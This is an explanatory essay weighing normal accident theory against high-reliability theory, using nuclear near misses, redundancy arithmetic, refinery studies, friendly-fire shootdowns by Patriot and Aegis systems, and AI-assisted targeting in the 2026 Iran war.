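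The Air Force doesn't seem to have learned much from the incident. When the crisis began two months later, it raised the number of these flights from 12 to 66 a day, and one of the routes still crossed Alaska. If the chance of such an error on each flight stayed the same, these errors would have become five and a half times as frequent.

### The Thule bomber crash

In November 1961 the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, lost contact with the early warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The line to the air defence headquarters in Colorado was dead too. Two separate failures at the same moment seemed unlikely, so officers suspected an attack and ordered the whole alert force to prepare for takeoff. The cause was a single failed telephone switch in Colorado. The telephone company, AT&T, had assured the government that the lines had separate backups, but it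 had not provided them.

A bomber circling over Thule settled the matter by contacting the radar station. The bomber was a good backup because it didn't depend on the telephone lines.

On January 21, 1968, another B-52 on this duty caught fire after cushions stowed near a heating vent ignited. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base, less than 20 minutes after the pilot had reported the emergency. The conventional explosives in its four nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

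Sagan argued that the backup had created a new way to produce a false warning. If the bomber had hit the radar station, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the aircraft it relied on to find out why the radar had gone silent, as it would in a Soviet attack. A nuclear explosion at the base would have made the mistake more convincing. The design of the bombs prevented that explosion, which counts as a good defence, but it was luck that the aircraft, which nobody was flying, crashed seven miles from the base.

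The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. It kept them ready on runways instead, which removed this hazard without adding another safeguard.

### Two false alarms from warning systems

On November 9, 1979, computers at the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. A technician had put a training tape into a computer in live use. The data looked right to the operators because they had trained on similar attacks. Within minutes, missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews prepared for takeoff, and President Carter's emergency command aircraft took off without him. After six minutes, satellites had still not confirmed the attack, and officials decided not to act.

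Correcting the error took six minutes, a fifth of a 30-minute missile flight. It was that fast because the satellites were independent of the computer with the tape in it. High-reliability theorists can fairly claim this as a cross-check that worked as intended, but Perrow's supporters can reply that the alarm came from the training those theorists recommend.

The aftermath counts against high-reliability theory. A week later a State Department adviser, Marshall Shulman, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. In June 1980 a failed computer chip caused another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. It happened again three days later. Both times, officers called off the alert when the warning systems showed no further signs of an attack.

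In the best-known Soviet case, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at an early warning center on September 26, 1983, when the satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Checks correctly showed that the satellite was working properly, but sunlight on cloud tops had looked like missile launches. Procedure required Petrov to report an attack. He had only minutes to decide, and he told his commanders that it was a false alarm before he knew that it was. He relied partly on instinct and partly on the thought that the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles.

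The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the night could have ended differently with another officer on duty. That is possible, but Petrov could only report an attack, not order a launch. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, probably with less than 20 minutes left. They might have waited for ground radar to confirm the report, or they might have believed it right away, because relations with the United States were very tense and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

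High-reliability theorists would recognize Petrov's decision as an expert's judgment overriding a rule. But Soviet commanders had not given him that discretion, so his decision is little evidence that they had organized the center well.

### Sagan's conclusions

Sagan found that the American nuclear forces matched Perrow's description on every point. According to Perrow, Sagan also strengthened the theory by emphasizing bounded rationality and group interests. Under bounded rationality, people with limited time and information cannot work through all the consequences of what they do. Groups within an organization also pursue their own interests, which can make training ineffective and lead people to draw the wrong lessons from accidents. Borrie gives an example from the 1970s, when weapons scientists wanted more safety devices in warheads and the Air Force resisted because it preferred to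 spend the money on new weapons.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that additions like these replace Perrow's theory instead of extending it. He seems right about the role of group interests. An air force that prefers new weapons to safer ones would presumably do so even if the weapons were simple and loosely coupled. Moorestown and Thule are better evidence for Perrow, because in both cases separate precautions interacted in ways nobody had planned.

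Sagan did not think the military was incompetent. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that the organizations had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected. He wanted to shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever, and he held that citing the lack of a disaster was not enough.

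### Luck or good defences

Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses can show either how lucky the world has been or how well the system is defended. The Defense Department took the second view of the missile crisis and praised the military for "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants missiles taken off high alert, concedes that in most incidents only one or two of several safeguards failed. But it adds that in 1983, after a single misleading signal, very few safeguards remained to prevent a launch.

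The record of nuclear close calls can't settle which theory is right. Borrie reprints a list by the research institute Chatham House of 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear use seemed close. Suppose each had the same independent chance of leading to nuclear use. At 5 percent, all 13 would pass without nuclear use about half the time. At 10 percent they would do so a quarter of the time, and at 20 percent about one time in 18. The record therefore makes a chance much above 20 percent unlikely, but it is consistent with both 10 percent and one in a million. The list also mixes computer faults with deliberate confrontations, so the chances were surely not equal.

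A more useful test is what stopped each error. Designed defences worked in 1979, when satellites contradicted the computer, and in August 1962, when a controller spotted the lost bomber. At Moorestown, Vandenberg and the Soviet warning center, the error stopped for reasons that nobody had planned. At Thule, both designed defences and unplanned factors played a part. This record counts less against high-reliability theory than it appears to, because people write about these cases for being alarming. An error that a technician catches in ten seconds rarely ends up in a book, so the sample leaves out many of the successes.

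Both sides replied to Sagan in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. Perrow called Sagan's book extraordinary and thought it had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had set out to describe how certain organizations work and had never claimed that those organizations could avoid all accidents. He and Rochlin thought the two bodies of work complemented each other more than they competed.

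If La Porte is right, a list of near misses doesn't refute his group's findings. But the weaker claim, that accidents can become very rare, is less useful to a government deciding whether to keep missiles on alert. The government needs to know how rare, because even a very low accident rate may be too high when one accident could kill millions of people.

### When backups protect

The two sides disagree most directly about redundancy. High-reliability theorists see backups as a main source of safety, while Perrow and Sagan think backups can do more harm than good. Simple arithmetic shows that both can be right.

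Suppose each safeguard fails independently one time in 100, so two safeguards both fail one time in 10,000. Suppose also that a common cause disables every safeguard at once one time in 1,000, and that each safeguard has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an accident itself. The total risk is about 1.1 percent with one safeguard and 0.13 percent with two. A third makes almost no difference, because most of the remaining risk comes from the common cause and the new safeguard can also start an accident. Each safeguard after the third slightly increases the total risk.

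These figures are invented, but real safety devices do fail from common causes. In January 1961 a B-52 lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. On one of them, five of the six safety devices failed. If each device had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of five or more failing together would be about six in ten billion. They failed together because a bomb falling from a broken aircraft goes through much the same steps as one that a crew drops on purpose. The sixth device, a switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. Redundancy therefore worked at Goldsboro, but the safety margin was much smaller than six independent devices would have given.

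Leveson and colleagues think the two sides are describing different kinds of failure. Backups work well against random part failures, such as a worn-out pump, especially in loosely coupled systems like those the Berkeley group studied. Perrow was mainly worried about design errors, which a backup usually shares. A second Soviet satellite viewing the same clouds from a similar angle might also have reported missiles, whereas a radar would not have, because it doesn't detect light.

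Backups can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings, at each joint of its booster rockets. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they thought the second seal would hold if the first failed, but the cold affected both.

Sagan later applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. He argued that extra guards could reduce security in three ways: they may share a weakness (common-mode error), each may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and managers may take more risks because they feel protected (overcompensation). *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of the three. Because this was a simulation, it can show that the effects are possible but not how common they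 are.

An incident in August 2007 looks like social shirking. Air Force crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Several people should have checked whether the missiles carried live warheads, and none did. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and for 36 hours no one in the Air Force realized that the weapons were missing. People make good backups if somebody can tell whether they have done the check. On an aircraft carrier, each person who repeats an arresting-gear setting does so aloud, so the others would notice if someone skipped it.

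### Perrow's chart and accident rates

A statistical test would avoid arguments over single cases, but it needs a way to rate complexity and coupling without looking at accidents first. Perrow admitted that he may not have managed this. In his footnote he gave the example of air traffic control. If it has few accidents, an analyst may decide that it "must" not be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of that. He saw no way to avoid the problem in a scheme he had developed by examining the same systems it rated. He suggested testing the scheme on systems he had not covered, with more rigorous concepts.

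Leveson and colleagues say that Perrow's chart also doesn't match accident records. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. He placed manufacturing and mining in safer parts of the chart, but mines, oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous quadrant, separate from most manufacturing, so their poor record supports him. He also thought mining accidents were mostly component failures, which are common and preventable, and that system accidents were rare everywhere. He never predicted that complex systems would have the most accidents of every kind. Refuting him with accident rates would require sorting the accidents by type, and his definitions are vague enough that two analysts might well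 sort them differently.

Leveson and colleagues are more persuasive when they say that accident rates can be compared only between systems with similar hazards. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, but only the refinery handles large amounts of toxic and explosive material, so it would be more dangerous even if the two were equally complex. A fair test would compare systems with the same hazard but different levels of complexity.

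### Wolf's refineries and Sammarco's light switches

In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf noted that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book came out in 1984. He compared 36 oil refineries over the years 1992 to 1997.

Wolf measured complexity by the number of different states a refinery could be in. He looked at each point where the plant monitors or controls the process and counted the possible states of each parameter there, such as flow, pressure and temperature. He then multiplied all these numbers together:

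C = ∏ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of parameter k at point j in process i, and ∏ means that all the Qs are multiplied. If a point has three parameters that can each be low, normal or high, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Ten such points together have 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible states. No operator could have seen more than a tiny fraction of these, which is close to what Perrow meant by unfamiliar interactions. Wolf rated continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch processes, because a continuous process has a fixed order and little slack.

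Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions. This is probably the best statistical evidence for Perrow's theory. However, Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, points out that the study's index works only for refineries and that the study covered a narrow range of accidents. The index also rises with every added unit, so large refineries will tend to score high, and they have more pipes that can leak. A leak or fire can also have one simple cause, such as corrosion, so the counts can include events that are not system accidents.

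Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its record of accidental releases. He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. Despite the paper's title, this supports both theories. Perrow would say that a manager who cuts spare staff and equipment removes slack, while high-reliability theorists would call the same decision bad management.

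Sammarco tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes a system hard for its operators to understand. He had 32 people use both a complex and a simpler version of a simulated lighting control system on a computer. Half started with each version, so that practice would not favor either. They rated the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Of 15 measures of the software's internal structure, such as the number of independent paths through it, five correlated with these ratings.

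The experiment shows that designers can measure some of what Perrow described before a system is built. But the participants only rated how the system seemed to them, and the worst mistake they could make was switching on the wrong light, so the results are weak evidence about accident rates.

### Reconciling the theories

*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, partly because no safe record can rule out a future accident. An analyst can also redraw the boundaries of the system until an event does or doesn't count as a normal accident. For example, the 1979 alarm was one technician's mistake if the system is a computer at NORAD, but an unplanned interaction between training and live operations if the system is the whole warning network. Silvast and Kelman still recommend teaching Perrow's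 approach because designers and operators often ignore it.

High-reliability theory has a similar problem, because investigators can usually find a lapse in mindfulness after an accident.

In 2009, Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia tried to reconcile the two theories, arguing that they seem to conflict because they cover different points in time. High-reliability theory mostly concerns the long period in which people can still prevent an accident or catch it early, while Perrow's theory concerns what happens once failures have begun to interact. They accepted that this does not make either theory testable, and suggested reframing Perrow's theory to address that problem.

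The idea fits Thule quite well. Years of work on bomb design had made a nuclear explosion unlikely, but once the cabin was on fire, nobody could control where the aircraft came down. However, the idea doesn't settle how often good preparation is enough, which is what the two sides disagree about. Leveson and colleagues would ask which features of a particular design make accidents likely, rather than whether accidents are normal in an industry. That question is more practical for engineers and would let them compare two designs for the same job.

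Researchers could test both theories if they rated each system before looking at its accidents. Perrow's theory would lose support if complex, tightly coupled designs had no more system accidents than simpler ones with the same hazard and amount of use. High-reliability theory would lose support if organizations that follow its recommended practices had no fewer accidents than similar organizations that don't. Wolf's refinery study comes closest to the first test. The second would require data on failed or mediocre organizations, which the Berkeley group did not study.

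Nuclear forces will probably never have enough accidents for either test, so the evidence about them will continue to come from near misses, which governments often keep secret. Borrie notes that Britain has been even less open than the United States about its accidents.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Software that follows fixed rules has handled parts of nuclear operations, including warning, for decades. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to work without human control in this field, partly because an enemy could fool it with altered data. They expected cautious government agencies to adopt it late. AI models have since improved so much that this assessment of their abilities is out of date, but an enemy could still fool them this way.

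In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement with no means of verification. It also does not cover software that analyzes warning data or advises a leader, which could influence the decision considerably if the leader has only minutes to make it.

In 1979, officials could see that the satellites did not support what the computer showed. An AI model that combined data from all the sensors into one assessment might detect such a conflict within seconds, leaving more time to check. But if it reported only its conclusion, officials would no longer have a separate source to check it against for errors. Designers could avoid this by still showing the raw satellite and radar reports next to the model's assessment, on equipment that does not depend on the model.

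## Accidents in air defence and targeting

Air defence accidents are the best military evidence on how automation affects the risk of error. Air defence crews have repeatedly fired at the wrong aircraft, whereas no country has ever fired a nuclear weapon by mistake. The crews have also worked at close to machine speed for decades, because an incoming missile may leave them only a minute or two to respond. Many of these accidents are fratricide, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces.

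Crews recognize friendly aircraft partly through identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery or ship sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. An aircraft that does not answer may still be friendly, because the equipment at either end may have failed.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system. Its radar follows aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them, and the system can either wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically. Ding's *Machine Failing* examines the three dangerous encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

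On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have been heading for the battery itself. The operators received no IFF response to contradict this. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, and they accepted the software's classification and fired.

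Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot responded with a missile that destroyed the battery but hurt nobody. One error had provoked another, as can happen between enemies, but it went no further because the battery no longer worked.

About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track", the apparent path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it would fire once its launchers were ready. When the crew obeyed an order to ready them, the system fired at the false missile and hit the real aircraft.

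In the Tornado case, a person decided whether to fire, but had only about a minute and no independent information. In the F/A-18 case, the automatic mode removed that final human decision, and the person who gave the order may not have realized it.

### Two in 11 or three in 12

Scharre counts two fratricides in 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, while Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, or 25 percent. Ding appears to include the encounter with the F-16, which adds one to both numbers even though the Patriot did not fire at the aircraft.

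Both figures leave out the many times the Patriot detected a friendly aircraft and did not fire, so they make it look extremely error-prone. In a 2005 review of the system's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even very unlikely failures might kill somebody.

Suppose there were 2 million observations, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake. On average there would be two shootdowns, and the chance of at least one would be 86 percent. A test with 10,000 observations would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. So a system can pass its trials and still shoot down its own side's aircraft in a large war.

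Earlier warning signs weaken this defence of the Patriot. Its problems with IFF had already appeared in training exercises, and pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

### Explaining the Patriot accidents

Normal accidents theory fits the F/A-18 case best. Radars that were each working normally together created a false target, and the automatic mode left no slack for questioning it. Ding accepts that this interaction would have been hard to discover during development.

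Perrow's concept of a system accident fits the Tornado shootdown less well. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault, and operators' training did not cover it. The system was tightly coupled, since operators had only a minute to decide, but the accident began with a known fault. This makes it closer to what Perrow calls a component failure accident.

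High-reliability theory focuses on the crews, who were fairly inexperienced and relied too much on the software's output. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over firing. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had little time or information to overrule the system. He seems right about the time, but a crew that knew about the anti-radiation missile problem might still have hesitated. The Army had not taught the crews about it.

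After the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project to study how alert and disciplined the operators were. The researchers eventually reviewed 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming operators too much. They found poor initial concepts that had become difficult and expensive to correct.

Neither theory explains why the IFF problem lasted so long. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the deficiency had never received a robust fix.

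### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had entered Iranian waters to investigate reports of speedboats attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a system that automatically tracks and classifies aircraft and matches weapons to targets.

The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis correctly showed that the plane was climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. The ship fired two missiles. Only four minutes passed between the plane's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire.

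Investigators have offered two main explanations for the false report. One, reconstructed by the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway, concerns the numbers Aegis uses to label aircraft. The Vincennes was following the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby American ship, the Sides, had entered it as track 4131. The computer apparently kept 4131 for the airliner and then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, the answer described the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

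The other, simpler explanation is that as the airliner approached, the crew may have read its falling distance from the ship as a falling altitude.

If the track numbers caused the crew's error, this was nearly a textbook system accident. Combining two records of one aircraft and reusing a free number are each sensible, but together they gave the crew correct data about the wrong plane. Ding objects that the designers should have foreseen this and provided an alert whenever a number changed. If the crew instead confused distance with altitude, a poor display and four minutes of pressure are enough to explain the error, without any hidden interaction.

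High-reliability theorists would point to the crew's limited experience using Aegis under stress. According to a *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites, the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. Congress and the Navy also blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit that expectation. Later studies disputed this and put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

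In the mid-1970s, long before the ship was built, Matt Jaffe argued that the Aegis displays should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe was an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam. He lost the argument, so operators in combat had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the change in their heads or on paper.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, finished its interviews about Aegis testing in March 1988, four months before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. It found that tests on land involved no actual missile firings, and that crews at sea could guess the direction and timing of the simulated attacks. Perrow's usual objection, that investigators pick out the relevant warning only after an accident, is therefore weaker here. Yet the Navy's 153-page accident report mentions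 the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the main contractor for Aegis.

### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Automation bias contributed to the Tornado shootdown, because the operators accepted the system's wrong classification. On the Vincennes, the system's altitude data was right and the crew misread it. Teaching crews to distrust their software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner and might have made errors like the Vincennes crew's more common.

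A crew needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong, which is harder than deciding how much to trust it in general. The crew needs experience with the software's failures and displays that show how it reached a conclusion. A Patriot operator who could see that the software had classified a target mainly by its speed and path, with no IFF reply, would at least have known what to doubt, but might have had no way to find out more in one minute.

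### Ding's theory of software development

As part of what he calls software development lifecycle theory, Ding argues that contractors write military software with too little input from its users. The American military has typically bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials first fix the requirements, then a contractor designs the system, writes the code and tests it, and the military puts it into service. Aegis followed this pattern. Jaffe recalled that RCA would send the Navy a requirements document and get one meeting of a few hours in return.

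Ding argues that this leads to accidents in several ways. Designers produce controls that are hard to use in combat. On an early Patriot, according to the Army psychologist John Hawley, an insect could have changed the settings by landing on the controls. Designers also misjudge how soldiers will use a system, so they miss dangers that appear only in the field. Even known dangers often go unfixed. Hawley said the Army fielded the early Patriot controls anyway because it had already spent the money.

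The method survives partly because large contractors have profitable programs built around it and many procurement officials have spent their careers working with it.

To distinguish his theory from its rivals, Ding looks for accidents that came from a known weakness that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have removed. His clearest example is a Patriot battery that failed to fire.

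### The missile strike at Dhahran

In the last days of the Gulf War in 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery should have intercepted it, but the battery's clock had drifted by about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous operation. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, a value that binary arithmetic cannot store exactly, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each count. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in a third of a second, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

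Specialists already knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run a Patriot for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal", since people understood the cause, and that the Army could not have prevented it by improving its own organization.

His argument about Perrow is persuasive, because there was a single, well-understood fault and it built up over days, which is the opposite of tight coupling. His second conclusion goes too far. The contractor's distance from its users explains why the fault was there, but the Army could have kept the error small without new software by ordering crews to restart the computer every few hours. An organization that studied its minor faults closely might have told its crews how long they could safely run the computer.

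### A collision at sea

Ding finds the same pattern on the destroyer John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship had touch-screen steering, and its backup mode let crew members at different stations take control, which confused them about who was steering. When the Navy later asked its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

The case also complicates high-reliability theory. The captain did not understand some of the automated functions, so he had become used to running the system in backup mode, which removed some of its safeguards. High-reliability theorists value the freedom to depart from standard procedure, but his workaround made the ship more dangerous because he couldn't see everything it changed. The crew were also badly tired and poorly trained on the system, conditions those theorists would expect to find in an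 accident.

### The Kabul airlift

Ding's contrasting case is a success, the Kabul airlift of August 2021. The US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of the city in 17 days, as the Taliban took control of Afghanistan. It scheduled flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its software unit, which develops programs in short cycles and gets feedback from users throughout.

The operation grew far beyond what the tool could handle, and the tool began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours, the Kessel Run team had tested and installed several fixes, while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights. Kessel Run's former head said this would have been impossible with software delivered in one large release. Lockheed Martin had begun an earlier effort to modernize the same kind of software in 2006, but a decade later that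 effort still had little contact with its users.

The case shows that this way of working can shorten correction time, but it is much weaker evidence that it can prevent accidents. A planner who lost the tool for an hour could delay a flight or use another method, while a Patriot crew cannot delay an incoming missile. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that a mistake would have had milder consequences, such as an aircraft landing somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He also doubts that constant updating would suit nuclear command and control.

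### Weighing Ding's theory

Ding studied three accidents and one success. Since the waterfall method was typical, the military presumably used it for many systems that never had a serious accident. The method also can't explain why one ship had an accident and a sister ship with the same software did not. Comparing accident rates between similar weapons built by different methods would provide much stronger evidence.

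The Patriot also raises a difficulty for Ding. The Army had feedback, because exercises, operational tests and frightened pilots had all revealed problems with identification. Ding can answer that this feedback came too late to change the design, but the Army could still have changed the training course, which left out the danger of confusing an aircraft with a missile. That omission is an ordinary organizational failure, and high-reliability theory accounts for it well.

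Involving users early should also catch some faults more easily than others. A sailor who tried the Aegis display for an hour would probably have asked for the altitude trend. Ghost tracks appeared only when several radars operated close together, so no user testing a prototype would have seen them.

Still, Ding describes his theory as an account of earlier causes, not a complete replacement for the other two, and on those terms it holds up well. It explains why crews so often face needless complexity and poor information. The resulting harm depends on how much time they have and how well they have trained for such failures.

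### The Gettysburg shootdown

All three explanations can be checked against a more recent accident. Early on December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found many contributing problems. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had responded to an American attack with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. The ship's IFF equipment worked only intermittently. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed several times. A helicopter landing on the ship had forced the crew to reduce radar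 coverage until shortly before the launches, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

The people on duty did not know that the IFF system was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning. Observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so they labelled the jets "unknown" and then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

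The two launches came within about a minute of each other. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. That delay was several times as long as the interval between the launches. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

This case looks more like Three Mile Island than either of the older air defence cases does. Several independent sources of information failed or weakened on the same night. Any one of them might have exposed the error. The crew also relied on equipment they wrongly believed was working.

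But the investigators called the accident entirely avoidable, and much of their evidence supports high-reliability theory. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's attack. One official complained that a two-day joint exercise had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. Crew members had not properly reported the equipment failures to their superiors. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk.

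Some evidence also supports Ding's theory. Navy officers said the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the fleet, and by December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to limited joint training, too little backup from the crew and poor cohesion, and does not mention software. The investigation does mention software, which is an improvement on the Vincennes report, but it held the captain responsible and judged his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy had removed him about a month after the shootdown.

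Better technology evidently did not remove the danger. The Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis than the Vincennes, and far better sensors, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, so the ships' crews must have made many correct decisions under the same pressure.

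The Truman's deployment also included the kind of accidents that critics of the Berkeley studies of peacetime carriers expected when carriers went to war, though one deployment can't establish an accident rate. In February 2025, the Truman collided with a merchant ship. A jet with failed brakes later went overboard from the hangar as the ship turned to evade a missile, and a week after that, in May, an arresting cable failed and the carrier lost another F/A-18. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a faulty part for the cable failure, and listed poor maintenance, too few people and insufficient training as contributing factors. It added that the pace of combat had strained the crew.

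### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 has added four American aircraft to the record of such accidents. Three were F-15E fighters that Kuwaiti air defences shot down during an Iranian attack on the war's third day, local time, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service also lists the three losses as friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

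The "air defences" that hit the three jets may have been a fighter rather than a missile battery. Air Data News relays reports from unnamed sources that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three. Iranian pilots later said on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*), a claim Iran has an obvious interest in making.

If a single pilot did fire all three missiles, one mistaken belief was enough to produce three identical errors without any shared software, and the number of missiles on the aircraft set the upper limit on such errors. The case would then be a useful warning against assuming that automation is to blame for fratricide.

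On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft fired on it, according to a preliminary official finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot ejected and survived. The command said the incident followed several drone and missile threats from Iran, but it has not explained how the mistake happened. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire.

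These four losses are well established, but their causes are not. Nothing published so far shows whether software misidentified any of the aircraft.

### Maven and faster targeting

Air defence crews hurry because a missile may be coming. Officers who plan attacks on buildings usually have more time, unless their own side decides to move faster.

The main American tool for speeding up such planning is the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over much of the work, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and lets officers plan strikes in one program. This cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's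 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets in Iran and choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that the system, which then included Anthropic's AI model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Producing 1,000 targets in a day means producing one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs an hour to compare old and new satellite photographs of a site, checking 1,000 sites in a day would require about 42 analysts working around the clock. Software that produces the list faster does not reduce this work. Software could also do some of the comparing, but only if someone sets it up to do so and gives it current photographs.

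### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are somewhat higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

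The school stood on what had been part of a military base. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, notes that it had existed for several years and had its own website. Satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance. Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note about them. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says investigators found that the two main failures were that people missed the note and that the military's systems did not share information with each other.

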